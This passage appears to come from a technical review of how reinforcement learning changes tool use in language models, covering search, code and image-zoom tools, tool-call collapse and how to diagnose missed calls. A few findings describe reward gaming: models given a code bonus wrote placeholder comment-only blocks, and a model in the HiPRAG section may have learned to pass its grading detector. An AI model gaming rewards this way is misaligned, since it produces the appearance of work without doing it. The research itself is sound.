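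The model answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, although one would expect every rollout on them to fail. On 831 of those, every rollout in the group was correct, so all the advantages were zero and GRPO had nothing to learn from. The other 866, almost a tenth of the training set, had a mix of right and wrong answers. On these the update probably rewarded correct guesses from memory, although a passage outside the official evidence may sometimes have helped.

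When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents, models trained on the complete collection scored 2 to 6 points higher than models trained on the old one. This gap was larger than the differences between the four training methods they compared. When they instead dropped the unanswerable questions from training, the gap nearly disappeared, which suggests those questions caused it.

The main comparison used Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights, in five combinations of model and call format. With an outcome-only reward and a limit of four calls, the trained models averaged between 1.72 and 2.13 searches per question. This reward also gave the highest accuracy in three of the five combinations, ahead of methods that assign credit to individual steps. With a limit of 32 calls during training and testing, the 8-billion-weight model made about eight searches per question but scored about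 5 points lower. The number of calls a trained model makes therefore depends partly on the limit the developer sets, and more calls do not necessarily improve accuracy.

### Models that search too much

In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the published 7-billion-weight Search-R1 model, which Jin and colleagues had trained with an outcome-only reward. The model searched on every question. With a different prompt that made it answer from memory, it got 27.6% of the questions right, so the search was arguably unnecessary for more than a quarter of them. *SE-Search* (2026) describes the same method as relying on a fixed single search per question. This looks more like a routine than a judgement about when to search.

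The 27.6% includes lucky guesses, and a model can't verify a fact just by recalling it. Still, Lin and colleagues make a fair point that the reward gives the model no reason to skip a search it doesn't need. They also trained two smaller models in several ways. In the table, awareness is an F1 score for the decision not to search. It combines the share of the model's answers from memory that were right with the share of questions it could answer from memory that it answered without searching. A model that always searches scores 0.

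| Training | Qwen2.5-3B: accuracy | Awareness | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward, no search engine | 23.1 | 23.1 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Answer reward, with search | 38.1 | 0.1 | 40.7 | 2.1 |
| Same, minus 0.05 per call if correct | 33.2 | 47.3 | 36.2 | 53.4 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 54.0 | 39.0 | 60.6 |

AdaSearch first trains the model to answer both with and without search, and then trains it to judge whether its memory is good enough for the question. The resulting model made 34% to 38% fewer searches than the model trained on the answer reward alone, but the models that almost always searched were the most accurate. In these tests, unnecessary searches took extra time and money but didn't reduce accuracy, while the simple penalty lowered scores by 4.5 to 4.9 points because it made the models skip searches they needed.

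Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, found that the number of unnecessary searches can grow during training. They took questions that a 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly at step 20 with zero, one or two calls. At step 240, the model made substantially more calls on all three groups of questions, and on some questions the extra results led it to a wrong answer.

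Part of this rise may come from how they chose the questions. The number of calls on a question varies from one attempt to the next, so questions that happened to get few calls at step 20 will tend to get more later, even if the model's habits stay the same. The overall averages point the other way:

| Mean calls per question | Prompted, no reinforcement learning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multi-hop questions | 3.43 | 3.16 |
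| Qwen3-4B, single-hop questions | 2.27 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-hop questions | 4.04 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single-hop questions | 1.36 | 1.05 |

Both findings can be true, since a model may search more on questions it once answered easily and less on the rest. Some of the remaining calls were unnecessary. When Chen, Zong and colleagues added a training signal based on whether the model could answer each question without the search engine, the smaller model made 18% fewer calls on multi-hop questions. Its accuracy rose by an average of 1.85 points over seven question sets.

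Tool calls grew most steeply in mathematics with a Python tool. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on worked examples and then with an outcome-only reward, and its calls on hard competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. They then continued training with a reward that subtracted 0.05 for each call in a correct rollout. Across three test sets, the 7-billion-weight model then made 66.7% fewer calls than its outcome-only version (1.7, down from 5.1), and a 32-billion-weight model made 60.7% fewer (1.1, down from 2.8).

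Zeng and colleagues describe the calls they removed as unnecessary, but the percentages refer to all calls. Average accuracy fell by about one point in the smaller model and rose slightly in the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy fell most on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 40.0% to 35.8%. Its average number of calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 on easy school problems but was still 2.5 on the 2025 AIME problems.

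Lin and colleagues used the same penalty of 0.05 and lost far more accuracy. A model can often do a calculation without Python, but it can't work out a birthplace it has never learned. The penalty was also smaller relative to the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers in the mathematics experiment, where a correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, making that gap twice as large. Zeng and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to search engines.

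Call counts also grow in agents that make far more calls. In *VGR-Searcher* (2026), an agent that searches for text and images averaged 143.4 calls per rollout in the first ten updates and 174.7 in the last ten, while its mean reward rose from 0.432 to 0.603. That run does not isolate the effect of rewarding only the answer.

Large laboratories may have better data, but a brief search found no 2026 technical report or system card from one of them with call counts over training. Some developers evidently consider skipped searches a risk. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, gives no positive reward to a search rollout with fewer than two successful calls, so that the model can't earn one by answering from memory alone.

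### What could explain the difference

The selection equation from the previous section predicts that models will search more where searching raises accuracy and less where it lowers it. The runs of Lin and colleagues fit this prediction. Their models scored 15.0 and 11.1 points higher when trained with a search engine than when trained without one. This compares separate models rather than rollouts with and without search from the same model, but with a difference that large, one would expect searching to spread. No comparable figure exists for the Llama model that skipped retrieval.

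Belonging to the Llama family is not enough to make a model skip retrieval. The model that skipped it was a Llama and most of the others were Qwen models, but the Llama model of Lin and colleagues searched almost every time, with no first stage to encourage it. The two Llama models differ in size and version, though, and the two studies used different prompts, algorithms, training questions and search engines.

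The model's habits at the start of training are a better-supported explanation. Song and colleagues trained the same Llama model with and without the 350-question first stage. With it, the model reached 64.8% on HotpotQA, compared with 20.8% when it answered without retrieval or further training. The search engine and the questions were evidently good enough for search to improve the model's answers once it had learned to use it. Without the first stage, the model seems to have made too few successful searches early on for the answer reward to reinforce searching.

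Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this. They first rewarded their 3-billion-weight model for retrieving text that contained the answer, which reduced the share of faulty rollouts to 14.6%. They then switched to exact match, and the share fell to 7.0%. Training with exact match from the beginning had left it at 23.4%. Exact match thus improved searching in a model that already searched fairly well. Zhao and colleagues trained a model without instruction training that couldn't reliably write calls in the JSON data format, and its training failed completely. It learned well with a simpler format.

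The strongest evidence on the search engine's role is still the experiment by Jin, Yoon and colleagues, in which calls fell quickly when the engine returned random passages. Missing documents should also reduce calls on the questions they affect. Zhao and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when documents were missing, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect on the number of searches.

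The training questions also affect how much a model searches. Song and colleagues' Qwen model retrieved more when trained on a mixture of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA than on either alone, and harder questions also led to more retrieval. The model earned more reward during training on 2WikiMultiHopQA alone than on HotpotQA alone, but then averaged 43.6% on the tests, compared with 54.6% after training on HotpotQA. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to a lack of variety in 2WikiMultiHopQA. Another reason might be that it contains many two-way comparisons, which a model can often guess.

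The training algorithm also has some effect on how often a model searches. After the first stage, the Llama model made more retrievals when trained with GRPO than with Reinforce++, the related method that Song and colleagues used for their main runs. Average accuracy was almost the same (59.0% and 58.9%).

None of these studies varied the base model, the starting habit, the search engine and the questions one at a time while recording the tool initiation rate and the accuracy of rollouts with and without a search. A useful first test would be to train the two Llama models without a first stage, using the same prompt, algorithm, search engine and questions for both. If the larger model still skipped retrieval and the smaller one still searched, the cause would have to lie in the models themselves.

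## What happened in models trained to run code or inspect images

A model that doesn't search answers from memory. Without running code, it can reason in text, and without zooming in, it can answer from its first view of the image. These last two alternatives depend only partly on memory, and a model can get better at both with practice.

### Code use that grew

In mathematics, code use has grown under an answer-only reward. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) first gave a 32-billion-weight model a cold start, meaning supervised fine-tuning on example solutions before reinforcement learning. They made the examples by replacing hand calculations in written solutions with Python code and its output. They then trained the model using PPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and no reward for using code or for code that ran.

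On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the share of responses containing code rose to almost 98% across saved versions of the model. The code also became nearly five times as long and started earlier in the response.

The final model solved 67.0% of the 2024 problems after 400 training steps. A version trained to reason only in text, with its own cold start, solved 40.0% after more than 1,000 steps. This 27-point difference between separately trained models fits the selection equation, as do the results Lin and colleagues got with search.

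The average response also shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, which Feng and colleagues attribute mainly to code replacing long written calculations. So tool use doesn't always make a rollout longer, and in mathematics a preference for short outputs could even favour tool use.

In *CoRT*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two much smaller models, with 1.5 billion weights each, and both also came to use code more often. The reward subtracted 0.1 if a response contained code and none of it ran. Only responses with code could incur this penalty, so code use grew despite a slight incentive to avoid Python. In one model, the share of responses with code rose from 86% to above 95%, but the average number of code blocks per response fell from 4.4 to about 3.5, so the average alone would have given the impression that the model was ceasing to use code.

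### Code that disappeared, and code that did nothing

Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) saw the opposite in a pilot run for *DeepEyesV2*, where they applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, without a cold start. Early in training, the model occasionally tried to write Python, but the code was often faulty or failed to run. It gradually stopped writing code and gave only short reasoning followed by an answer. The selection equation predicts this when calls fail often. The paper plots response length and the number of calls for this run but gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether the answers became less accurate.

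A second pilot run added a bonus for writing code. At first the model wrote code that worked. Later it wrote exactly one block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. Such a model has a tool initiation rate of 100%, even though its code usually computes nothing. *CodeDance* (2025) describes the same comment-only code when every successful call is rewarded.

Hong and colleagues then gave their main model a cold start and rewarded it for correct answers and valid formatting. Before reinforcement learning, the model used tools on most questions. Afterwards it used them on markedly fewer. Its accuracy rose from 47.1% to 52.7% on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, and from 56.8% to 63.7% on MMSearch, which tests searching with images. The number of calls per rollout still varied widely, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned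 to call tools when they were useful. The variation rules out the earlier habit of one block per question, but the number of calls would also vary widely if the model skipped tools on questions where it needed them.

In *S1-VL* (2026), a model with image tools stopped calling them altogether. Because part of its reward gave full marks to rollouts without any calls, this result is not evidence about training that rewards only the answer.

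Tool calls can also disappear because training has broken the model. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports a coding agent whose training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 steps. Late in the run, a typical rollout was a single turn with no tool call. The model had written its shell commands into its prose, where no program would run them. A coding agent can't change files by reasoning in text, so the model had no way to succeed without the tool. The falling reward distinguishes this run from the collapses in which accuracy rises.

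### A model that stopped zooming in

*Diversity Over Frequency*, by Kim, Tan and Kim, gives the most detailed account of such a collapse. They took Mini-o3, the model that Lai and colleagues had trained to find small details by zooming in, and trained it further on 1,200 questions about how objects in photographs are arranged in three dimensions, such as which of two objects a man is facing. Some of these questions depend on a small detail, but many depend on how several objects relate across the whole scene.

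The training algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Like Lai and colleagues, Kim and colleagues did not penalise rollouts that exceeded the turn limit. They measured accuracy on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice questions, by sampling eight answers to each question and averaging the results.

When Mini-o3 was trained with a reward only for correct answers, its tool initiation rate fell from about 20% early in training to about 2% by step 80. Its accuracy rose from 54.5% before this training to 59.2%. The collapse also occurred in training on 6,000 questions from another dataset, SAT, where the rate fell from about 40% to almost zero.

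They then changed the training in several ways:

| Training on the 1,200 questions | Tool initiation rate, start to end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 20% → 2% | 59.2% |
| No tools in training or testing | 0% throughout | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used the tool | 20% → 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy regularization | 20% → 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy regularization, no tools | 0% throughout | 57.8% |

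The bonus made the model use zoom on every question but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. A different incentive, which rewarded tool use on questions where the model rarely tried it, raised tool use to nearly 100% within 20 steps but also improved accuracy only slightly. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) tested a bonus on an agent that operates a computer. The agent's use of spreadsheet tools rose from 3% to 33%, but its accuracy on new tasks did not improve.

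Entropy regularization works on the model's choice of tokens. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Kim and colleagues added the average entropy of a rollout to the training objective, multiplied by a weight λ:

λ = 0.03 × max(0.9 − H, 0)

where H is the current entropy. If H falls to 0.5, λ is 0.012, and training pushes the model towards more varied output. Once H reaches 0.9, λ is zero and the push stops. They chose this adjustable weight because a small fixed weight had little effect, while a large one could make the model mix languages or repeat itself endlessly.

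### Did the rollouts become more varied?

Kim and colleagues measured variety in both the text and the crops. For the text, they calculated the share of three- to six-token sequences that were distinct in the reasoning the model wrote before it zoomed in or answered. This share fell during training both with the plain answer reward and with the bonus, but stayed higher with entropy regularization.

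Crop overlap was measured across 50 sampled rollouts for each training question. The measure divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. The average was 0.554 with the plain reward, 0.557 with the bonus and 0.494 with entropy regularization. The model trained with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the one trained with the plain reward, but its crops still covered much the same regions.

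All three models scored almost the same (0.184 to 0.187) on an automatic measure of how well their crops matched the objects named in the question. The model trained for higher entropy therefore looked at more of the picture without choosing noticeably less relevant regions. Neither measurement tests whether seeing more regions improved its answers.

### Is early tool use a temporary aid to learning?

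Kim and colleagues compare tools to scaffolding. They think that zooming in early in training exposes the model to more visual evidence, and that what it learns remains useful after it stops zooming. As evidence, they point out that removing the tool lowered accuracy and that entropy regularization helped only when the tool was available. Most of the benefit of entropy regularization also lasted after they switched it off, and a model trained with it for only the first 60 steps reached 62.5% accuracy.

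The comparison with the tool removed is weak evidence. The difference is only 1.1 points, and Kim and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds, so it is unclear how much accuracy would vary by chance. The scoring adds some uncertainty because they used another model to identify which option each answer had chosen. People checked 128 answers from each of three conditions and disagreed with the scorer on 2.3% from the plain run, 6.25% from the bonus run and 5.5% from the entropy run. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but these rates are large compared with a difference of about one point.

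Mini-o3 had already learned to reason by zooming in. Removing the tool took away visual evidence and also forced the model to abandon this habit at the first step. Some of the lower accuracy without the tool may come from that disruption.

The 3.7-point advantage of entropy regularization over the plain reward looks more convincing, but it may be overstated. It compares the regularized run's best validation accuracy at any point in training (62.9%) with the level where the plain run plateaued (59.2%), and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

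A fairer comparison is between the two runs with the entropy term, since both figures are the best of their run. The model reached 62.9% with tools and 57.8% without them, a difference of 5.1 points. Without the entropy term, tools made a difference of only 1.1 points. This is the strongest evidence that the benefit of varied exploration depends on having a tool, although it appears to rest on single runs.

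More zooming during the test is unlikely to explain the 3.7-point improvement. By the end of training, the initiation rate was 3% in the entropy run and 2% in the plain run. If the rates were similar on the test questions, the extra calls could account for at most about one point, and most of the improvement must come from better direct answers.

The better answers could come partly from longer reasoning rather than from seeing more crops, if longer reasoning helps with these questions. The reasoning kept getting longer in the entropy run, but settled at about 130 tokens in the plain run. The run that used the entropy term only early on can't separate the two explanations, because both the crops and the reasoning changed during those 60 steps. The length of the reasoning in the entropy run without tools would help separate them, but Kim and colleagues don't report it.

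Higher entropy does not always help. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) recommends switching off the entropy bonus when training models to use code, because more randomness can amplify noise from the tool's feedback and destabilise training.

Kim and colleagues also tested three of their models on CV-Bench-3D, a set of 1,200 questions about depth and distance. Mini-o3 scored 77.6% before the spatial training. Training with the plain reward lowered this to 76.7% and with the bonus to 74.5%, while entropy regularization raised it to 78.8%, a gain of about 14 questions. Qwen2.5-VL, the general model Mini-o3 was built from, scored 82.9%, so the spatial training did not recover what the model had lost on this test when it learned to zoom.

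The repeat experiment on medical images used another model, OpenThinkIMG, which can read text in an image, detect and outline objects, mark points and draw axes. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, its tool use fell during training both with the plain reward and with entropy regularization. With a bonus, tool use rose until the model used tools on nearly every question. This suggests that the collapse isn't limited to zooming or to spatial questions.

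The accuracy results are much weaker evidence. The model scored 46.34% with the plain reward, 47.23% with the bonus and 48.78% with entropy regularization. These percentages match 209, 213 and 220 correct answers out of 451, the size of the usual VQA-RAD test set. The bonus would then have added four correct answers over the plain reward and entropy regularization eleven, too few to rule out chance. This repetition also had no version without tools, so it doesn't test whether early tool use helped the model learn.

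### When the tool doesn't return an image

A better test of the crops' value is to let the model keep calling the tool but withhold the picture. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, although they trained it on other questions. They trained two versions on the same 65,000 example solutions from the DeepEyesV2 data. One version received the images its tool calls produced, while the other received a short placeholder indicating that the image had been skipped, in both training and testing.

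After this cold start, the two versions were about equally accurate, with the version without returned images scoring 1.39 points higher on average over six sets of visual questions. The returned images therefore seem to have added little on these tests. Shao and colleagues propose that the useful part is the text the model writes when it calls a tool, because the model has to state where to look and what to look for.

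They then trained both versions with GRPO, using the same settings and a reward weighted 80% toward accuracy and 20% toward format. The version that received images had stopped using tools by step 300. At step 800 it made no calls on any of the six question sets, and at step 900 its average initiation rate was 0.1%.

The version with the placeholder also stopped calling the tool, but only temporarily. In a check at step 200, none of its responses contained a call, but by step 400 it was using the tool again. Its average initiation rate was 83.4% at step 700 and 75.2% at step 800. Shao and colleagues describe this as stable, but it is a drop of eight points, and on one set of high-resolution images the rate fell from 79.6% to 59.0% over the same interval.

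A tool that returns nothing could remain in use if calling it neither helps nor hurts, because tool-using and tool-free rollouts are then equally accurate and the selection equation predicts no trend in either direction. A returned image, by contrast, gives the model more to process and can mislead it by showing the wrong region. Shao and colleagues cite an audit in which only 57% of returned crops contained the object in question. A fixed placeholder is easier to ignore, which would also explain why models kept calling a tool that returned one but stopped when the tool returned random passages in the search experiment of Jin, Yoon and colleagues.

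Chance could also explain the contrast, since Shao and colleagues report one such run for each version and the placeholder version also collapsed temporarily. They suggest that the model receiving images learned to answer directly, which earned a comparable reward in fewer steps. They don't claim that their collapse has the same cause as the one in Hong and colleagues' pilot run, which used a different algorithm and reward.

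The collapse had mixed effects on accuracy. On V\*Bench, which asks about small details in large images, the version with images fell from 78.5% before reinforcement learning to 75.4% at step 800, or six fewer correct answers out of 191. On one high-resolution set, it improved from 69.3% to 76.6%. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the improvement from training with a zoom tool also appears when the tool is unavailable, which helps explain how accuracy can rise while zooming disappears.

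Continuing to call tools didn't guarantee good answers either. On CV-Bench-3D, the placeholder version called its tool on 98.8% of questions at step 800, but its accuracy had fallen from 73.7% to 56.8% during reinforcement learning. A developer who tracked only the initiation rate would have preferred this model to one that had stopped calling tools.

### Fewer calls, or calls that come too late

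A model can also keep calling its tool but use it only to check an answer it has already worked out. Li, Tang and colleagues distinguish two uses of code in mathematics: calculation, where the code produces a result that the reasoning doesn't yet contain, and verification, where the code confirms a result the model has already worked out in text.

One paper compared two 32-billion-weight models with almost the same average accuracy (81.8% and 81.3%). The first learned from 800 solutions by a model that had received only a general instruction to use Python. A language model classified each piece of the first model's code and labeled 68.2% as verification, although another passage of the paper gives 82.4%. The second model began with 30 solutions that people had edited by hand, inserting a hint to use Python whenever the original started a tedious calculation in text. Verification made up 48.9%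 of this model's code.

On the 2024 AIME problems, the second model used 40% to 50% fewer tokens for comparable accuracy. Neither model had gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that an outcome-only reward causes late checking. But such a reward depends only on the answer, so it gives a model no direct reason to stop checking late.

The tool initiation rate and call depth can't detect when a model goes from using code to calculate to using it only to check its work. Suppose a model makes one call per problem throughout training. At first the call performs the main calculation, but later it only repeats one the model has already done in text. The initiation rate stays at 100% and the call depth at 1. The position of the call is more informative. Feng and colleagues divided the starting position of the code by the length of the response, and this ratio fell during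 training, so their model was not drifting towards late checks.

A late check with code is still useful if it gives a different result and the model corrects its answer. Li, Tang and colleagues also observed models that received a result from Python and then recalculated it by hand, apparently without relying on the output.

A model's text is a poor guide to how much it uses a tool. *WebCoder* (2026) describes a model that was trained to build web pages and can take screenshots of its work. During training, the model used words about inspecting the page more often in its reasoning, but it did not take correspondingly more screenshots.

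## How to tell whether fewer tool calls do harm

When a model makes fewer tool calls, it may have learned to do without the tool, it may be guessing on questions it should look up, or both. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to skip unnecessary searches and compared it with a model trained on the answer reward alone. The arrows run from the answer-reward model to the SAAS model.

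| Question set | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 2.26 → 0.56 | 73.9% → 74.0% |
| HotpotQA | 3.02 → 0.96 | 57.6% → 53.6% |

On TriviaQA, the SAAS model made three quarters fewer searches without losing accuracy. On HotpotQA, its accuracy was four points lower, so some of the searches it skipped were probably useful.

This comparison needs a second model that still searches. Within a single training run, rising accuracy can hide the harm from skipped calls, so a developer has to estimate how well the model would have done if it had called a tool on the questions where it didn't.

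### Testing with the tool on and off

The simplest test is to run one saved version of the model on the same questions with and without the tool, then take the difference between the scores. Hu and colleagues made this comparison. Kim and colleagues' run without tools measures something different, because they banned the tool during training, which produces a different model.

After a collapse, a difference near zero confirms only that the model doesn't use its tool. A model that never calls its tool scores about the same in both tests, whether or not a call would have helped.

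A tool's measured benefit also depends on whether the prompt still describes the tool when the model can't use it. Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images, before any further training. It scored 61.2% with a zoom tool and 53.0% with neither the tool nor its description. When the prompt described the tool but the program blocked calls to it, the score dropped to 40.0%. The tool's apparent benefit is therefore 8.2 points against the first baseline and 21.2 against the second. Ma and colleagues chose the first because the second would count the harm from describing an unavailable tool as part of the tool's benefit.

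### What the zoom tool contributed during training

Ma and colleagues then trained two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, with GRPO on about 15,000 questions, rewarding only correct answers. Only Qwen3-VL had learned to zoom before its release. Every 80 updates, they tested each model with and without the zoom tool on six sets of questions about fine visual detail.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Change | Qwen3-VL | Change |
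|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% → 63.4% | +15.0 | 53.0% → 69.3% | +16.3 |
| Accuracy with the tool available | 41.9% → 65.4% | +23.4 | 61.2% → 74.2% | +13.0 |
| Difference due to the tool | −6.4 → +2.0 | +8.4 | +8.2 → +4.9 | −3.3 |

(Changes and differences use unrounded scores.)

A model's improvement with the tool available equals its improvement without the tool plus the change in the difference between the two scores. For Qwen2.5-VL, 15.0 of the 23.4 points came from better direct answers. Most of the other 8.4 came from the tool no longer lowering the model's score, as it had before training. Qwen3-VL improved more without the tool than with it, so it came to need the tool less.

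Ma and colleagues also added up the size of both changes over the whole run. The tool's share of the total was about 30% for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. The total counts increases and decreases alike, so the 22% mostly reflects a shrinking advantage from the tool.

A small overall difference can hide large effects that cancel out. Ma and colleagues therefore divided the questions into those the model got wrong without the tool and those it got right, and checked what happened to each when the tool was available:

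difference = answers corrected − answers spoiled

They split both terms again by whether the model made a call, because the tool's description alone can change an answer. The part corrected by calls is a product of three factors:

call gain = P(wrong without tool) × P(call, if wrong without tool) × P(right, if it calls on such a question)

These factors separate the two explanations for a fall in calls. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong without the tool, calls the tool on half of those, and corrects a quarter of the answers where it calls. The call gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5 points. If the model's direct answers improve until only 20 are wrong, the call gain drops to 2.5 points, but the fall in calls does no harm. If the model still gets 40 wrong but calls the tool on only a quarter of them, the call gain also drops to 2.5 points, this time because the model is skipping calls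 it needs.

In the experiment, the clearest improvement was that tool calls became less likely to cause errors. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on a question it could answer without it, it got the answer wrong 39.8% of the time before training and 4.4% afterwards. For Qwen3-VL, the rate fell from 15.7% to 6.8%. The models did not clearly improve at correcting their own failures. Tool calls corrected 9.7% of Qwen2.5-VL's failures before training and 13.2% afterwards. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 41.1% and 36.6%. The confidence intervals for these correction rates overlapped in both models.

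These correction rates are hard to compare over time, because the models stop failing the easier questions as they improve. Calls became substantially more successful on the questions the models had failed at the start, but improved little on those they still couldn't answer without the tool.

Some corrections may also have been luck. Human annotators and another AI model both judged the crop helpful in 93.0% of Qwen3-VL's corrected answers, but only 63.4% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

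Two variants of the training tested how much these results depended on access to the tool and on the reward. In one, the models trained without the tool. Their final accuracy without tools was within a point of that of the models trained with it, which suggests that ordinary practice produced most of the improvement in direct answers. When Qwen2.5-VL got the tool back for testing, its calls spoiled almost no answers, but only because it made so few.

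The other variant added 0.1 to the reward when the model called the tool and answered correctly. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool more often, whether or not it needed help with the question, so it corrected more wrong answers but also turned more right answers wrong. Each call was only modestly more likely to correct a failure. Qwen3-VL behaved much the same in all variants.

### Checking the missed calls by hand

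Ma and colleagues also looked for calls that Qwen2.5-VL should have made. From three of the question sets, they took the questions that the model got wrong without the tool, both before and after training. With the tool available, the trained model still got 370 of them wrong, and it had not called the tool on 271 of those.

The model made no tool call in 271 of its 370 failures. Two members of the team examined a random 100 of these and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. If that rate holds for all 271, missed calls account for about 222 of the 370 failures, or 60%. The model had become much better at answering directly, but it still skipped calls when zooming in was the sensible next step.

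A call might not have led to the right answer, though. In the 99 failures with a call, the model cropped the wrong region 52 times. In another 37 it cropped the right region but still answered wrongly, and in the other 10 the detail was hard to make out even after zooming. If calls had corrected the 222 missed cases at the model's overall rate of 13.2%, it would have gained about 29 correct answers. The actual gain would probably have been smaller, since these were its hardest questions.

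Hand labelling has two other limits. The labellers knew the model had failed, which can make a missed call look more obvious than it was. The sample also contained only wrong answers, so it can't show how many skipped calls were harmless.

### Paired rollouts with and without search

Tang and colleagues measure the need for search one question at a time. During training, the current model answers each question four times with the search engine disabled and four times with it enabled. The results determine a label:

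| Correct with search disabled | Correct with search enabled | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Any number | No search needed |
| 0 | 1 or more | Search needed |
| 1 | Any number | Undetermined |
| 0 | 0 | Undetermined |

Labels that mark whether a question needs a search are used to decide which searches to penalise, but they can also help diagnose a drop in tool calls. A drop on questions that need no search is probably harmless, whereas a drop on questions that need one is a warning sign.

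The labels go out of date as the model learns. Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8% accuracy when they updated the labels during training, and 42.8% when they kept the labels from before training.

Some of a drop in searching could therefore be justified, but models don't automatically search less when they need it less. Three models trained on the answer reward alone searched on every test question they could have answered from memory. In another run, a fixed penalty on searches made them fall sharply, and training collapsed around step 250.

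Four rollouts are a small sample. On a question with two possible answers, a model that guesses at random gets at least two of four right 69% of the time (11/16), and the question then counts as needing no search. A question can also be labeled "no search needed" when search helps. If two of four rollouts are correct without search and all four are correct with it, the question still gets that label, although search doubled the success rate. Comparing the number of correct rollouts with and without search avoids this second problem.

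After a collapse, even comparing rollouts with search enabled and disabled can fail to show the tool's value, because the model may not search in either group. A developer could add a third group in which the model has to search, to measure how searching affects its answers. This would underestimate the tool's value if the model had become worse at using it through lack of practice.

### Counting unnecessary and missing searches

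Another approach is to examine the individual steps of a rollout. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to divide rollouts into steps with a search and steps without one. They stopped the model just before each search and told it to answer from its own knowledge. If the answer stayed the same, they counted the search as unnecessary. For each step without a search, they had GPT-4o answer the same sub-question, and counted a missing search if the two answers disagreed.

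They tested two 7-billion-weight models on four sets of multi-hop questions:

| Model | Unnecessary searches (share of steps with a search) | Missing searches (share of steps without one) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher, by Song and colleagues | 20.2% | 63% |
| Search-R1, by Jin and colleagues | 27.7% | 34% |

In R1-Searcher's rollouts without any search, the share of missing searches was over 72%. A model that searches on every question can also miss searches, because it may look up one fact and recall the next from memory.

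The count of missing searches is a count of wrong steps, so it includes misread passages and faulty reasoning, which another search might not fix. GPT-4o's answer may itself be wrong. The rate can also fall while the harm grows. If a model answers 10 steps without searching and gets 6 wrong, the rate is 60%. If it later answers 50 steps that way and gets 20 wrong, the rate drops to 40%, but the number of errors more than triples.

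Wu and colleagues also compared the number of searches with the number of facts needed to answer each MuSiQue question. This comparison doesn't require another model's judgement. When R1-Searcher made fewer searches than the number of facts needed, it was right 13% of the time, compared with 32% when the numbers matched. Search-R1's figures were 20% and 31%. Questions that need more facts are harder, and it is also easier to make too few searches on them, so missing searches may explain only part of the gap.

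Later that year, *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed both checks. To find unnecessary searches, it put each search query to the model as a separate question. To find missing searches, it had GPT-5 mini look for errors in the steps without a search. Six models rewarded only for answers and formatting had missing-search rates of 33.9% to 57.6%. Their unnecessary-search rates were 3.8% to 8.4%, far below the earlier figures.

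The new checks probably explain part of that drop. *HiPRAG* compares a rate of over 27% in earlier work with 2.3% for its best model, but the same base model already had a rate of 5.2% when trained without the new reward.

The missing-search rate doesn't track accuracy closely either. In a 3-billion-parameter model, a reward aimed only at missing searches reduced their rate from 47.5% to 16.9% and raised accuracy from 59.3% to 63.3%. A reward aimed at both kinds of error left the rate at 38.1% but gave slightly higher accuracy, 64.1%. The same detector supplied the reward and measured the result, so the model may have partly learned to write steps that passed the detector's check.

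*MetaRAG* (2026) uses a stricter test. A judge reads the whole rollout and counts a missing search only if the model should have searched again before answering. Reasoning errors don't count if the model already had enough evidence. By this standard, 35.6% of rollouts from a model trained with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, still lacked a needed search, compared with 30.1% for the paper's own method.

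### Why familiar benchmarks cannot settle the matter

A model's score on a familiar benchmark reflects both what it remembers and what it can find. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions meant to require long web searches. Without tools, one model answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. A model could therefore stop searching on many such questions and lose little accuracy, but become much worse at finding facts it doesn't know.

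Frequent searching doesn't prove that an answer came from the search. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model compared, more than half the queries took it from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result.

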